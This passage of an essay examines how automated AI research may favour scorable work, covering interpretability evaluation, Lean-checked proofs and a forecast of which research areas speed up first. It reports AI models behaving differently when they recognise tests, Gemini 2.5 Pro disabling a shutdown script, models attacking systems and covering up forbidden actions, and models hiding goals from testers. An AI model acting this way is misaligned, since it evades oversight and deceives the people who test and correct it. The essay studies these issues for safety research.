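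Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones usually leave some parts that still need judgement, and existing methods have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. A reader who becomes good at finding planted mistakes might also miss kinds that nobody thought to plant. Carlsmith's proposal is still worth trying, because it would use the kinds of research that agents do well to work on the kinds they don't. But companies would have to choose those experiments over ones that improve a product sooner, and his argument doesn't show that they will.

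### Whether safety is neglected or divided

The two Anthropic experiments are strong evidence that automated pipelines would not neglect safety research in general. Agents can already make progress cheaply on alignment failures that are known, common and quick to test. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding computing costs. That would pay one of their human researchers, at $150 an hour, for 6.4 hours.

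So alignment research is better described as divided than neglected. One part is becoming much cheaper, while work on rare failures, conceptual questions and what to measure still depends mostly on people. Whether companies neglect that work depends on how they use the savings, but the lower cost of the first part gives managers a reason to favour problems that agents can work on.

Substitution is the more likely problem for some of the ten failures. The risk is fairly low for prompt injection, because the benchmarks test behaviour close to what developers want to prevent, and the hidden tests and audits confirmed the improvement. The company with the sycophantic chatbot is at greater risk, because it could adopt the agents' best method, report that it had closed a quarter of the gap, and never find out why its chatbot gives in to users.

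The risk is greatest with deception. In the August experiment, deception meant that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. This is worth reducing, but the kind of deception that most worries Bowkis and colleagues is a model concealing its goals from the people testing it, and such a model might do very well on the benchmark. A company that counted a better score as evidence against scheming could stop looking for this more dangerous kind of deception.

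## Interpretability research without an agreed measure of success

A model can score well on a deception benchmark and still have hidden goals, which is one reason to look inside it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, interpretability researchers want to know what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour, which its outputs alone may not reveal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms, don't agree on what counts as success. The paper proposes a common framework for judging claims but still lists evaluation among the field's open problems.

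### Four ways to judge an explanation

Suppose a researcher takes on proposal 141, the question of why the hypothetical company's chatbot gives in to users. She concludes that the chatbot still favours its first answer after an objection, but that an internal signal of the user's displeasure overrides it. One could ask four things of this explanation:

- **Prediction:** does it forecast in which conversations the chatbot will give in?
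- **Readability:** can a person follow it?
- **Control:** does weakening the signal make the chatbot stand by correct answers?
- **Completeness:** does it cover everything in the network that contributes to giving in?

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of control without completeness. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found that this recognition was associated with a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This made the test more informative without fully explaining how the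 model recognises tests.

Readable explanations can also be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild it from the description. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions. The descriptions still grew more informative, and the researchers used other methods to check the cases they reported. But a critic objects in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that the describing model can hallucinate thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

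### Scores for descriptions and planted goals

Researchers have found ways to score parts of this work. A common one is to have a model describe what makes a neuron fire, then test whether the description predicts when it fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, had agents run experiments on the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and describe them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

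- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activity word by word. Substituting these predictions for a disabled neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

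The detection test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron fires only for Colorado, the description "American states" would still pass most comparisons with random text, since few random passages mention any state. Simulation is stricter, but the 73% figure applies only where neurons fire strongly.

Planted behaviours provide a clearer right answer. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated benchmark of this kind, in which agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with the comparison tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This benchmark is closer to what safety researchers want than a description score is, but success on it doesn't show that the agents would find a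 goal that nobody planted, which might leave different traces in the network.

Agents can also hill-climb on interpretability itself. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used an autoresearch loop to develop statistical models that are easy for AI agents to interpret. Older proxies for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, don't work across different types of model, so the paper replaced them with 200 tests. In each test, a language model is given only the printed form of a statistical model and answers a question about it, such as what the statistical model would predict if one input were 2.18 and the others 0. The interpretability score is the share of tests passed. A loop that maximises this score may produce models whose printed form is easy for an AI to calculate with but hard for people to follow.

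### How to score an explanation of a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. One much-studied circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers first have to locate its components. One way to test whether a component matters is activation patching, which replaces the component's output with its output on a different sentence and measures how much the model's answer changes. Researchers have automated much of this search. They also have to work out what each component does, which is harder to score.

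Agents began to take on this kind of work with MAIA, a 2024 system by Rott Shaham and colleagues that designed its own experiments and used the results to revise its hypotheses. In most earlier automated work, people had chosen the experiments and a model had only interpreted the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from published papers, along with lists of their components. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with the same function, and GPT-5 matched each group's description to one of the descriptions in the original paper. One of their scores was

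accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Kⱼ|) Σ 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)]

where m is the number of groups, and the inner sum runs over the components c in group Kⱼ. The human researchers' label for a component is y(c), the label that follows from GPT-5's match is ŷ(c), and 1[…] is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with eight components:

| Group's function, according to the agent | Components | Matching the human label | Share |
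|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the right name | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Notices which name appears twice | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Suppresses the repeated name | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The score is 0.58, the average of the three shares, even though six of the eight components (75%) have the right label. Every group counts equally, so mislabeling the only component in a group lowers the score by about 0.33.

The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to treat this result with caution. Claude could recite the circuit in the Mary and John example from memory, including the positions of individual components, but never mentioned this while analysing the circuit. To test how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results. Performance fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was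 relying at least partly on the evidence. With less noise, performance hardly fell, which could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern.

The human labels were also doubtful. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 other texts, it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of them. An agent that noticed this would get a lower score for contradicting the label.

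The score also doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer. The agent ran experiments, such as testing whether a component that handled people's names also worked for "the company" and "the client". A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, scored about as well. A developer who chose systems by this score would have little reason to include the experiments.

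Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score groupings of a model's components without human labels. If two components do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable components together. The human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings scored well below zero. The agent's average was lower than the human score on all five tasks, but its best attempt beat the human score on three. A pipeline could use this measure at scale, but the measure would reward finding components that behave alike even if the agent's description of what they do was wrong.

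### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

People have also moved interpretability towards measurable aims, for reasons that had little to do with automation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Researchers compared autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the original activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reproduction would have been very useful, but Nanda and colleagues on the team didn't know what to conclude when an imperfect score improved.

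Researchers learned more from practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts of a kind that the detectors had not seen in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that need little compute and are trained directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also match autoencoders at tasks such as detecting poor-quality datasets. The two groups share members, so these results aren't fully independent. In 2025 the DeepMind team gave autoencoders lower priority, though it still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

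Drawing on this experience, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that each project have a real goal connected to safety and a proxy task that gives objective feedback on progress. Researchers may explore out of curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and should then try to show that their findings help with a proxy task. The task can be about understanding, such as finding a planted goal or testing a surprising prediction. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge Goodhart's law, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it if it does.

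They also recommend trying simple methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team didn't need to look at its internals.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, gives this as one reason for a similar change at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The interpretability team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations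 directly.

The team's main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides monitoring, Lindsey sees a growing need to investigate misbehaviour, since Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

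This is a move towards nearer aims more than towards scores. An investigator who explains why Claude covered up an action produces something useful within weeks, but may have no score to show that the explanation is right. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. A year earlier, according to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but was wary of letting them guide the research. His team usually picked an interesting behaviour and tried many tools until it understood that behaviour. The same team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, so evidence that practical aims are valuable isn't always evidence for working towards a proxy from the start.

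### The case for seeking full explanations

The main argument for completeness is that a complete explanation could reveal what a model might do in situations nobody has tested. A probe for harmful intent finds only what somebody trained it to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that better interpretability could make people much better at setting bounds on a model's possible errors. Setting such bounds requires a nearly complete explanation, because any unexplained part of the network could cause errors.

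A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods must beat simpler methods on practical tasks, work will survive by passing that test, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that breakthroughs could be lost, writing "We think this might be true!" They want part of the field to keep doing basic research, but they expect it to attract too many people anyway because researchers enjoy it, and they consider practical work neglected.

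Researchers disagree about how far away a full explanation is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues nearly the opposite in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, most researchers had concluded that they had to untangle a network with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before studying it. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and according to *Media Monitor* (2026), he now believes it was detecting a V shape common to both.

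Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and measure. *Media Monitor*, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, also reports sceptics' reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

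The estimates of 90% and 0.01% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. A researcher might know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata's figure also depends on what counts as one function. His tool sometimes reported that a neuron for the Titanic had unrelated functions, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

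### What the results can justify

The shift in priorities away from sparse autoencoders looks like a sound response to evidence. Researchers compared them with methods that need much less compute, on tasks they cared about, and the simpler methods usually did as well or better. The earlier work was closer to neglect, specifically substitution, since much of it improved a reconstruction score without settling whether the features helped anyone understand a model. Researchers discovered this by choosing better proxy tasks. Autoencoders may still be useful for open-ended discovery, because tasks such as detecting harmful intent favour probes by supplying the labelled examples that probes need.

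The same results are much weaker evidence about full explanations, because they show only that one tool disappointed on tasks that don't require a full explanation. Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious goals might still succeed with time and investment. If Cammarata is right, two leading teams have turned away from full explanations just as these were becoming easier to find, but if he is wrong, they have saved years of work. Each team can be right about its own next project while the field does too little basic research, since every team may assume that another will do it. Judging whether this is happening would require counting who still works on full explanations and asking experts to compare what an extra year of either kind of work would achieve.

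Agents could make the ambitious programme easier to carry out. Cammarata wants them to run experiments on networks at a scale people can't manage, and Tigges and colleagues show that agents can already describe neurons well enough to pass several tests. A pipeline could do this for every new model and report the percentage of neurons it had described. But that percentage would be a proxy for understanding the network, and Cammarata himself warns against optimising such a score directly. The company with the sycophantic chatbot could have a description of every neuron and still need somebody to work out which ones make the chatbot give in.

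## Theory after machine-checked proof

Unlike interpretability researchers, who disagree about what makes a good explanation, mathematicians have long agreed on what makes a proof. Their difficulty was the effort needed to check one. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), the computational complexity bloggers Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch described papers with long, specialised proofs that few qualified referees were willing to go through. They expected software to do much of the checking, so that referees could focus on whether a theorem deserved publication. By autumn 2026, AI companies were publishing machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures.

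### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker that most of these results use, is a programming language in which theorems and proofs are both code. A small core program applies fixed rules of logic to each step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author would do roughly this:

1. **Define the terms.** A whole number n is even if there is a whole number r such that n = r + r.
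2. **State the theorem.** If a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. **Write the proof.** Since a = r + r and b = s + s for some r and s, a + b = (r + s) + (r + s).
4. **Run the checker.** Lean accepts the proof because every step follows from the rules. It would reject a proof that used r × s in place of r + s.

An author who can't prove a step can write "sorry" to mark it as an assumption, as the newsletter writer mvidmar explains. A finished proof must not depend on any such assumption.

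Once a theorem is stated, the checker can score any attempt to prove it. An agent can submit thousands of attempts and get a verdict on each without taking up an expert's time. It can also split the theorem into smaller claims and check those separately, so it gets feedback long before the proof is complete.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow because Lean requires the steps that people skip. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of a classic proof about randomised algorithms, which assumes that a computer can quickly perform a few simple operations on strings of bits. This is so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of his own account of the proof, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean, where one has to work with a mathematical model of a computer. Before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major new result about randomised computation,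 and Fortnow added that readers could perhaps ignore what he had written. OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down took 17 hours to translate and check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

### Three results from autumn 2026

The first result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes time

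(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of conditions. The exponent in the second factor grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no such c exists.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, note that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Anthropic released its own refutation, also with a Lean proof, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, but people had chosen the target 27 years earlier.

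The second result is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under constraints such as a factory's limited supply of steel and labour. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the number of steps in his method also grows with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and OpenAI published such an algorithm on 24 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes the proofs in that release as machine-checked.

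The same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the number of edges needed to walk between any two corners of a polytope is never more than its number of faces minus its number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is enough to connect any two of its corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample to Hirsch's suggestion in 2010, and attention shifted to the polynomial version, which says that the number of edges needed is always below some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

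In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls posing this question for a public online collaboration in 2010. He later listed it among the projects he suggested for mathematicians working with AI. OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked its model to do or how much people steered it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof without reading it because it had a Lean certificate.

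These results make it hard to argue that pipelines neglect theory in general. An earlier OpenAI release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it was given more than 3,700. None of the three results above is about machine learning, but a theorem about a training method is just as checkable once somebody has stated it.

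Agents may also make progress on problems that people neglect. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, even if it has an easy solution. When an OpenAI model disproved another conjecture in May, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggested that people had made little progress because they believed it was true, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. An agent can try both to prove a conjecture and to disprove it.

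### What a proof checker can't judge

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Suppose the theorem about even numbers is mistakenly written so that n and r can be any real numbers. Lean will accept the same proof, but the theorem is now useless, because every real number is the sum of two halves and therefore counts as even.

Someone has to look for such mistakes. After the ETH announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though for the weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), more than any computer could store. The theorem is true and settles Impagliazzo and Paturi's question, but it doesn't help solve real 3-SAT problems faster.

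Lean also cannot check whether a definition describes the right thing. The Hirsch question matters because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Theorists usually model the method as a walk from corner to corner of a polytope. If some walks are very long, the method in that model must sometimes be slow. Huiberts calls this model "a gross oversimplification", because real software uses tricks such as slightly shifting the constraints. She and her colleagues had already proved that one version with shifted constraints runs in polynomial time. The hard part of explaining why the simplex method works well in practice is finding a better definition of the method.

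The same difficulty would arise in alignment theory if the hypothetical company wanted to prove that a training method prevents sycophancy. The simplest definition is that a chatbot is free of sycophancy if it never changes an answer when a user objects. But a chatbot that ignored every correction would satisfy that definition. A better one would let the chatbot change its answer when the objection is good evidence that the answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

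P(right | objection) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the chatbot's confidence before the objection, a is the share of right answers that users dispute, and b is the share of wrong answers that they dispute. The company might allow the chatbot to give in only if the result is below 50%.

Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right (p) and users dispute 80% of wrong answers (b). If they also dispute 20% of right answers, a disputed answer has a 69% chance of being right, and the chatbot should stick to it. If they dispute only 5% of right answers, the chance falls to 36%, and the chatbot may give in. The company can therefore make the same behaviour count as sycophantic or reasonable by choosing which users to measure, and Lean would accept a valid proof under either choice. The definition also leaves out flattery of users who haven't objected to anything. Agents could probably help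 a good deal with the proof, but only once the company had settled on a definition.

There is also no score for choosing the next question. ETH was useful because it implied that many other problems were hard, and theorists now need something to replace it. One candidate is that 3-SAT always takes at least 2^(n^0.99) time. The new algorithm is slower than that for large n, so it doesn't rule this out. But a weaker hypothesis implies less about other problems, and the next algorithm is more likely to refute a stronger one. Lean can check proofs of what each candidate implies, but theorists have to judge which one is worth building on.

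A proof can also be correct without anyone being able to explain why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". When only a machine has checked a proof, the whole field lacks that intuition. The page for Anthropic's ETH paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still has to become scientific understanding.

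### The mathematicians' declaration

On 8 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, which 10,000 agents had produced under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed it.

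The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics and that it could speed up genuine understanding, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving problems, they write, is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could find one without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements faster than anybody can do this work. It would be substitution if that happened and the field came to treat the solutions as its progress.

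In 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, says that some AI companies care only about having solved a problem and neglect the work of understanding and developing the solution.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum with mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand at one end and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems at the other. Gowers is closer to the second group and doesn't want to suggest that its attitude is wrong. These mathematicians' goal is to solve the problem, so they would see less substitution in the same events. But he accepts the medallists' point that people learn from trying. At about 11, he failed to prove Fermat's Last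 Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood that subject better when he later met it in class.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that the standard for understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics but points out that long before AI, universities were rewarding people for the number of papers they published. If he is right, restraining AI companies would not solve the problem.

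Events after the declaration support one part of its argument and weaken another. People evidently still want to understand an answer after a machine has found it. Within days of the ETH refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that were clearer but gave up the best bounds, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler refutation. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof, and Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar on the linear programming results.

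However, these are among the most famous of several hundred results. ETH had three leading specialists assigned to it, and the field can't provide that many for each of the 372 problems in the October release. Results that attract less attention may remain Lean files that nobody has explained.

Agents could reduce the backlog by writing explanations. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them. Fortnow adds that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation of their ETH paper. But no verifier checks whether an explanation gives a reader the main idea. An agent that uses another model's grades to improve its explanations may learn to write text that only seems clear.

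### Problems that nobody has stated

How much pipelines contribute to theory seems to depend on whether someone has already stated the problem. They now put enormous effort into stated problems, including some that people had given up on. Proof checkers don't score work on new definitions and questions, and that work still depends mostly on people, much as conceptual alignment research does.

The best test of this division is a result about how many colours the plane needs so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the known minimum from four to five by finding a network of 1,581 points that could not be coloured with four colours. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) explains how OpenAI raised it to six. The proof shows that if any five-colouring existed, there would also be one with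 a special property called weak measurability, and then that no five-colouring has that property. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but using weakly measurable ones to prove something about all colourings was new. When Gasarch heard of the result, he assumed that OpenAI's model had instead searched for a larger network.

So an agent can find a fruitful concept. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, claimed less for the proof in May, when he said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. The plane-colouring idea, however, addressed a stated problem that people already wanted to solve. Lean could confirm that the idea worked by checking the proof it led to, whereas the company trying to define sycophancy has no such test.

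Matrix multiplication is a less clear case. In October OpenAI showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows no faster than about n^2.25. Gasarch, in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), says he had wondered whether 2.25 might be the best possible exponent but never considered that anybody might prove it. OpenAI proved it in November, for a standard model of computation. The agents had answered a question that an expert hadn't thought to ask, but it was part of the much older question of how low the exponent can go.

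Software has proposed fruitful conjectures too. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that looked for inequalities between properties of networks and kept those that held for every network it had stored. Mathematicians proved several of its conjectures. In 1988, for example, Fan Chung proved that the average distance between points in a connected network is at most the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the kind of statement to look for and the properties to compare, so the program was producing variations on a form of question he had supplied.

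These cases suggest that the boundary can move. Agents can already invent concepts that help to solve a stated problem, and software can generate conjectures of a given form. There is much less evidence that they can start a line of research by defining something new, as Impagliazzo and Paturi did with ETH. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that settling P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, will need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But Fortnow admits that in 2022 he did not foresee AI finding proofs at all.

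Companies have mostly given their models problems to solve, so the lack of AI-made definitions may reflect what the companies asked for. A good way to find out would be to have agents propose successors to ETH, mix these with proposals from people, and ask theorists two years later which ones had led to theorems they cared about. Few pipelines would be designed to allow two years for a score.

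## Forecasts of which research areas will speed up first

If AI speeds up some kinds of research much more than others, the slower areas can fall behind even when nobody cuts their funding. The order matters for AI safety because safety problems become more urgent as AI systems become more capable. A January 2026 essay, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecasts the order in which ten areas of AI research will start to progress ten times faster with AI's help, but it gives no dates.

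### The January 2026 forecast

Five of the areas are safety research: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check), AI control (ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five make AI systems more capable or cheaper: algorithms for pre-training (the stage when a model first learns from huge amounts of text), post-training (which shapes its behaviour afterwards), data generation, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the efficiency of training and running models.

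The essay's author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to a speed-up:

| Factor | Weight | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | Researchers can easily tell whether something worked |
| Compute against labour | 2.5 | Progress depends more on labour than on computing power |
| Insight against engineering | 1.5 | Most of the work is routine engineering |
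| Task length | 1.0 | The work divides into short tasks |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | AI companies want faster progress |
| Scheming risk | 0.4 | A misaligned model is unlikely to sabotage the work |
| Data availability | 0.2 | There are many papers and open codebases to learn from |

To make the ratings, the author skimmed papers and read AI-generated reports on the daily work in each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated every area. The author's own rating counted for five-eighths of the result and the models' average for three-eighths, so an 8 from the author and a 7 from the models would give 7.625. An area's score is the weighted average of its seven ratings,

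score = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where rₖ is the rating on factor k and wₖ is that factor's weight. The weights add up to 8.6. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the published scores, and the other two repeat the calculation with one factor left out.

| Area | Published score | Without compute against labour | Without feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 | 5.13 |
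| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.94 | 5.12 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 | 6.21 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 4.82 | 6.35 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 5.93 | 5.23 | 6.87 |
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **4.03** | **5.94** |
| Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
| Post-training | 6.21 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.18 | 6.31 |
| Training efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 | 6.25 |
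| Agent scaffolding | 7.35 | 7.65 | 7.29 |
| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.27** | **6.02** |

### How much depends on two factors

Alignment theory received a rating of 10 for compute versus labour because theorists need hardly any computing power. That rating accounts for 72% of its overall score. Without it, alignment theory drops to 1.60 and training efficiency rises to 7.84. The gap between the safety and capabilities averages also grows, from 1.24 to 3.23.

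Leaving out feedback quality has the opposite effect and almost closes the gap. The prediction that capabilities research will speed up first therefore depends largely on the judgement that its researchers can more easily tell whether something worked. The author agrees that this factor influenced the result most. Because the forecast is based on the assumption that poor feedback slows automation, applied to the areas judged to have poor feedback, it is not independent evidence that unscored work will fall behind.

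Adding up the factors is also questionable. The rating for compute against labour reflects how much extra labour would help an area, while the other six mostly reflect how soon AI could supply that labour, and an area needs both to speed up. If agents can't do alignment theory, its low need for GPUs won't help. One could instead multiply the average of the other six factors by the compute rating, expressed as a fraction of ten. Alignment theory would then score 1.6 and pre-training 1.4, the two lowest results, and the safety and capabilities averages would be almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.3.

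Some newer evidence suggests that computing power limits capabilities research less than the forecast assumed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff credit Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training had the lowest score of the forecast's five capabilities areas because it depends on computing power. If that dependence matters less than the forecast assumed, capabilities research has a larger advantage than the published scores suggest.

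### Objections to the forecast

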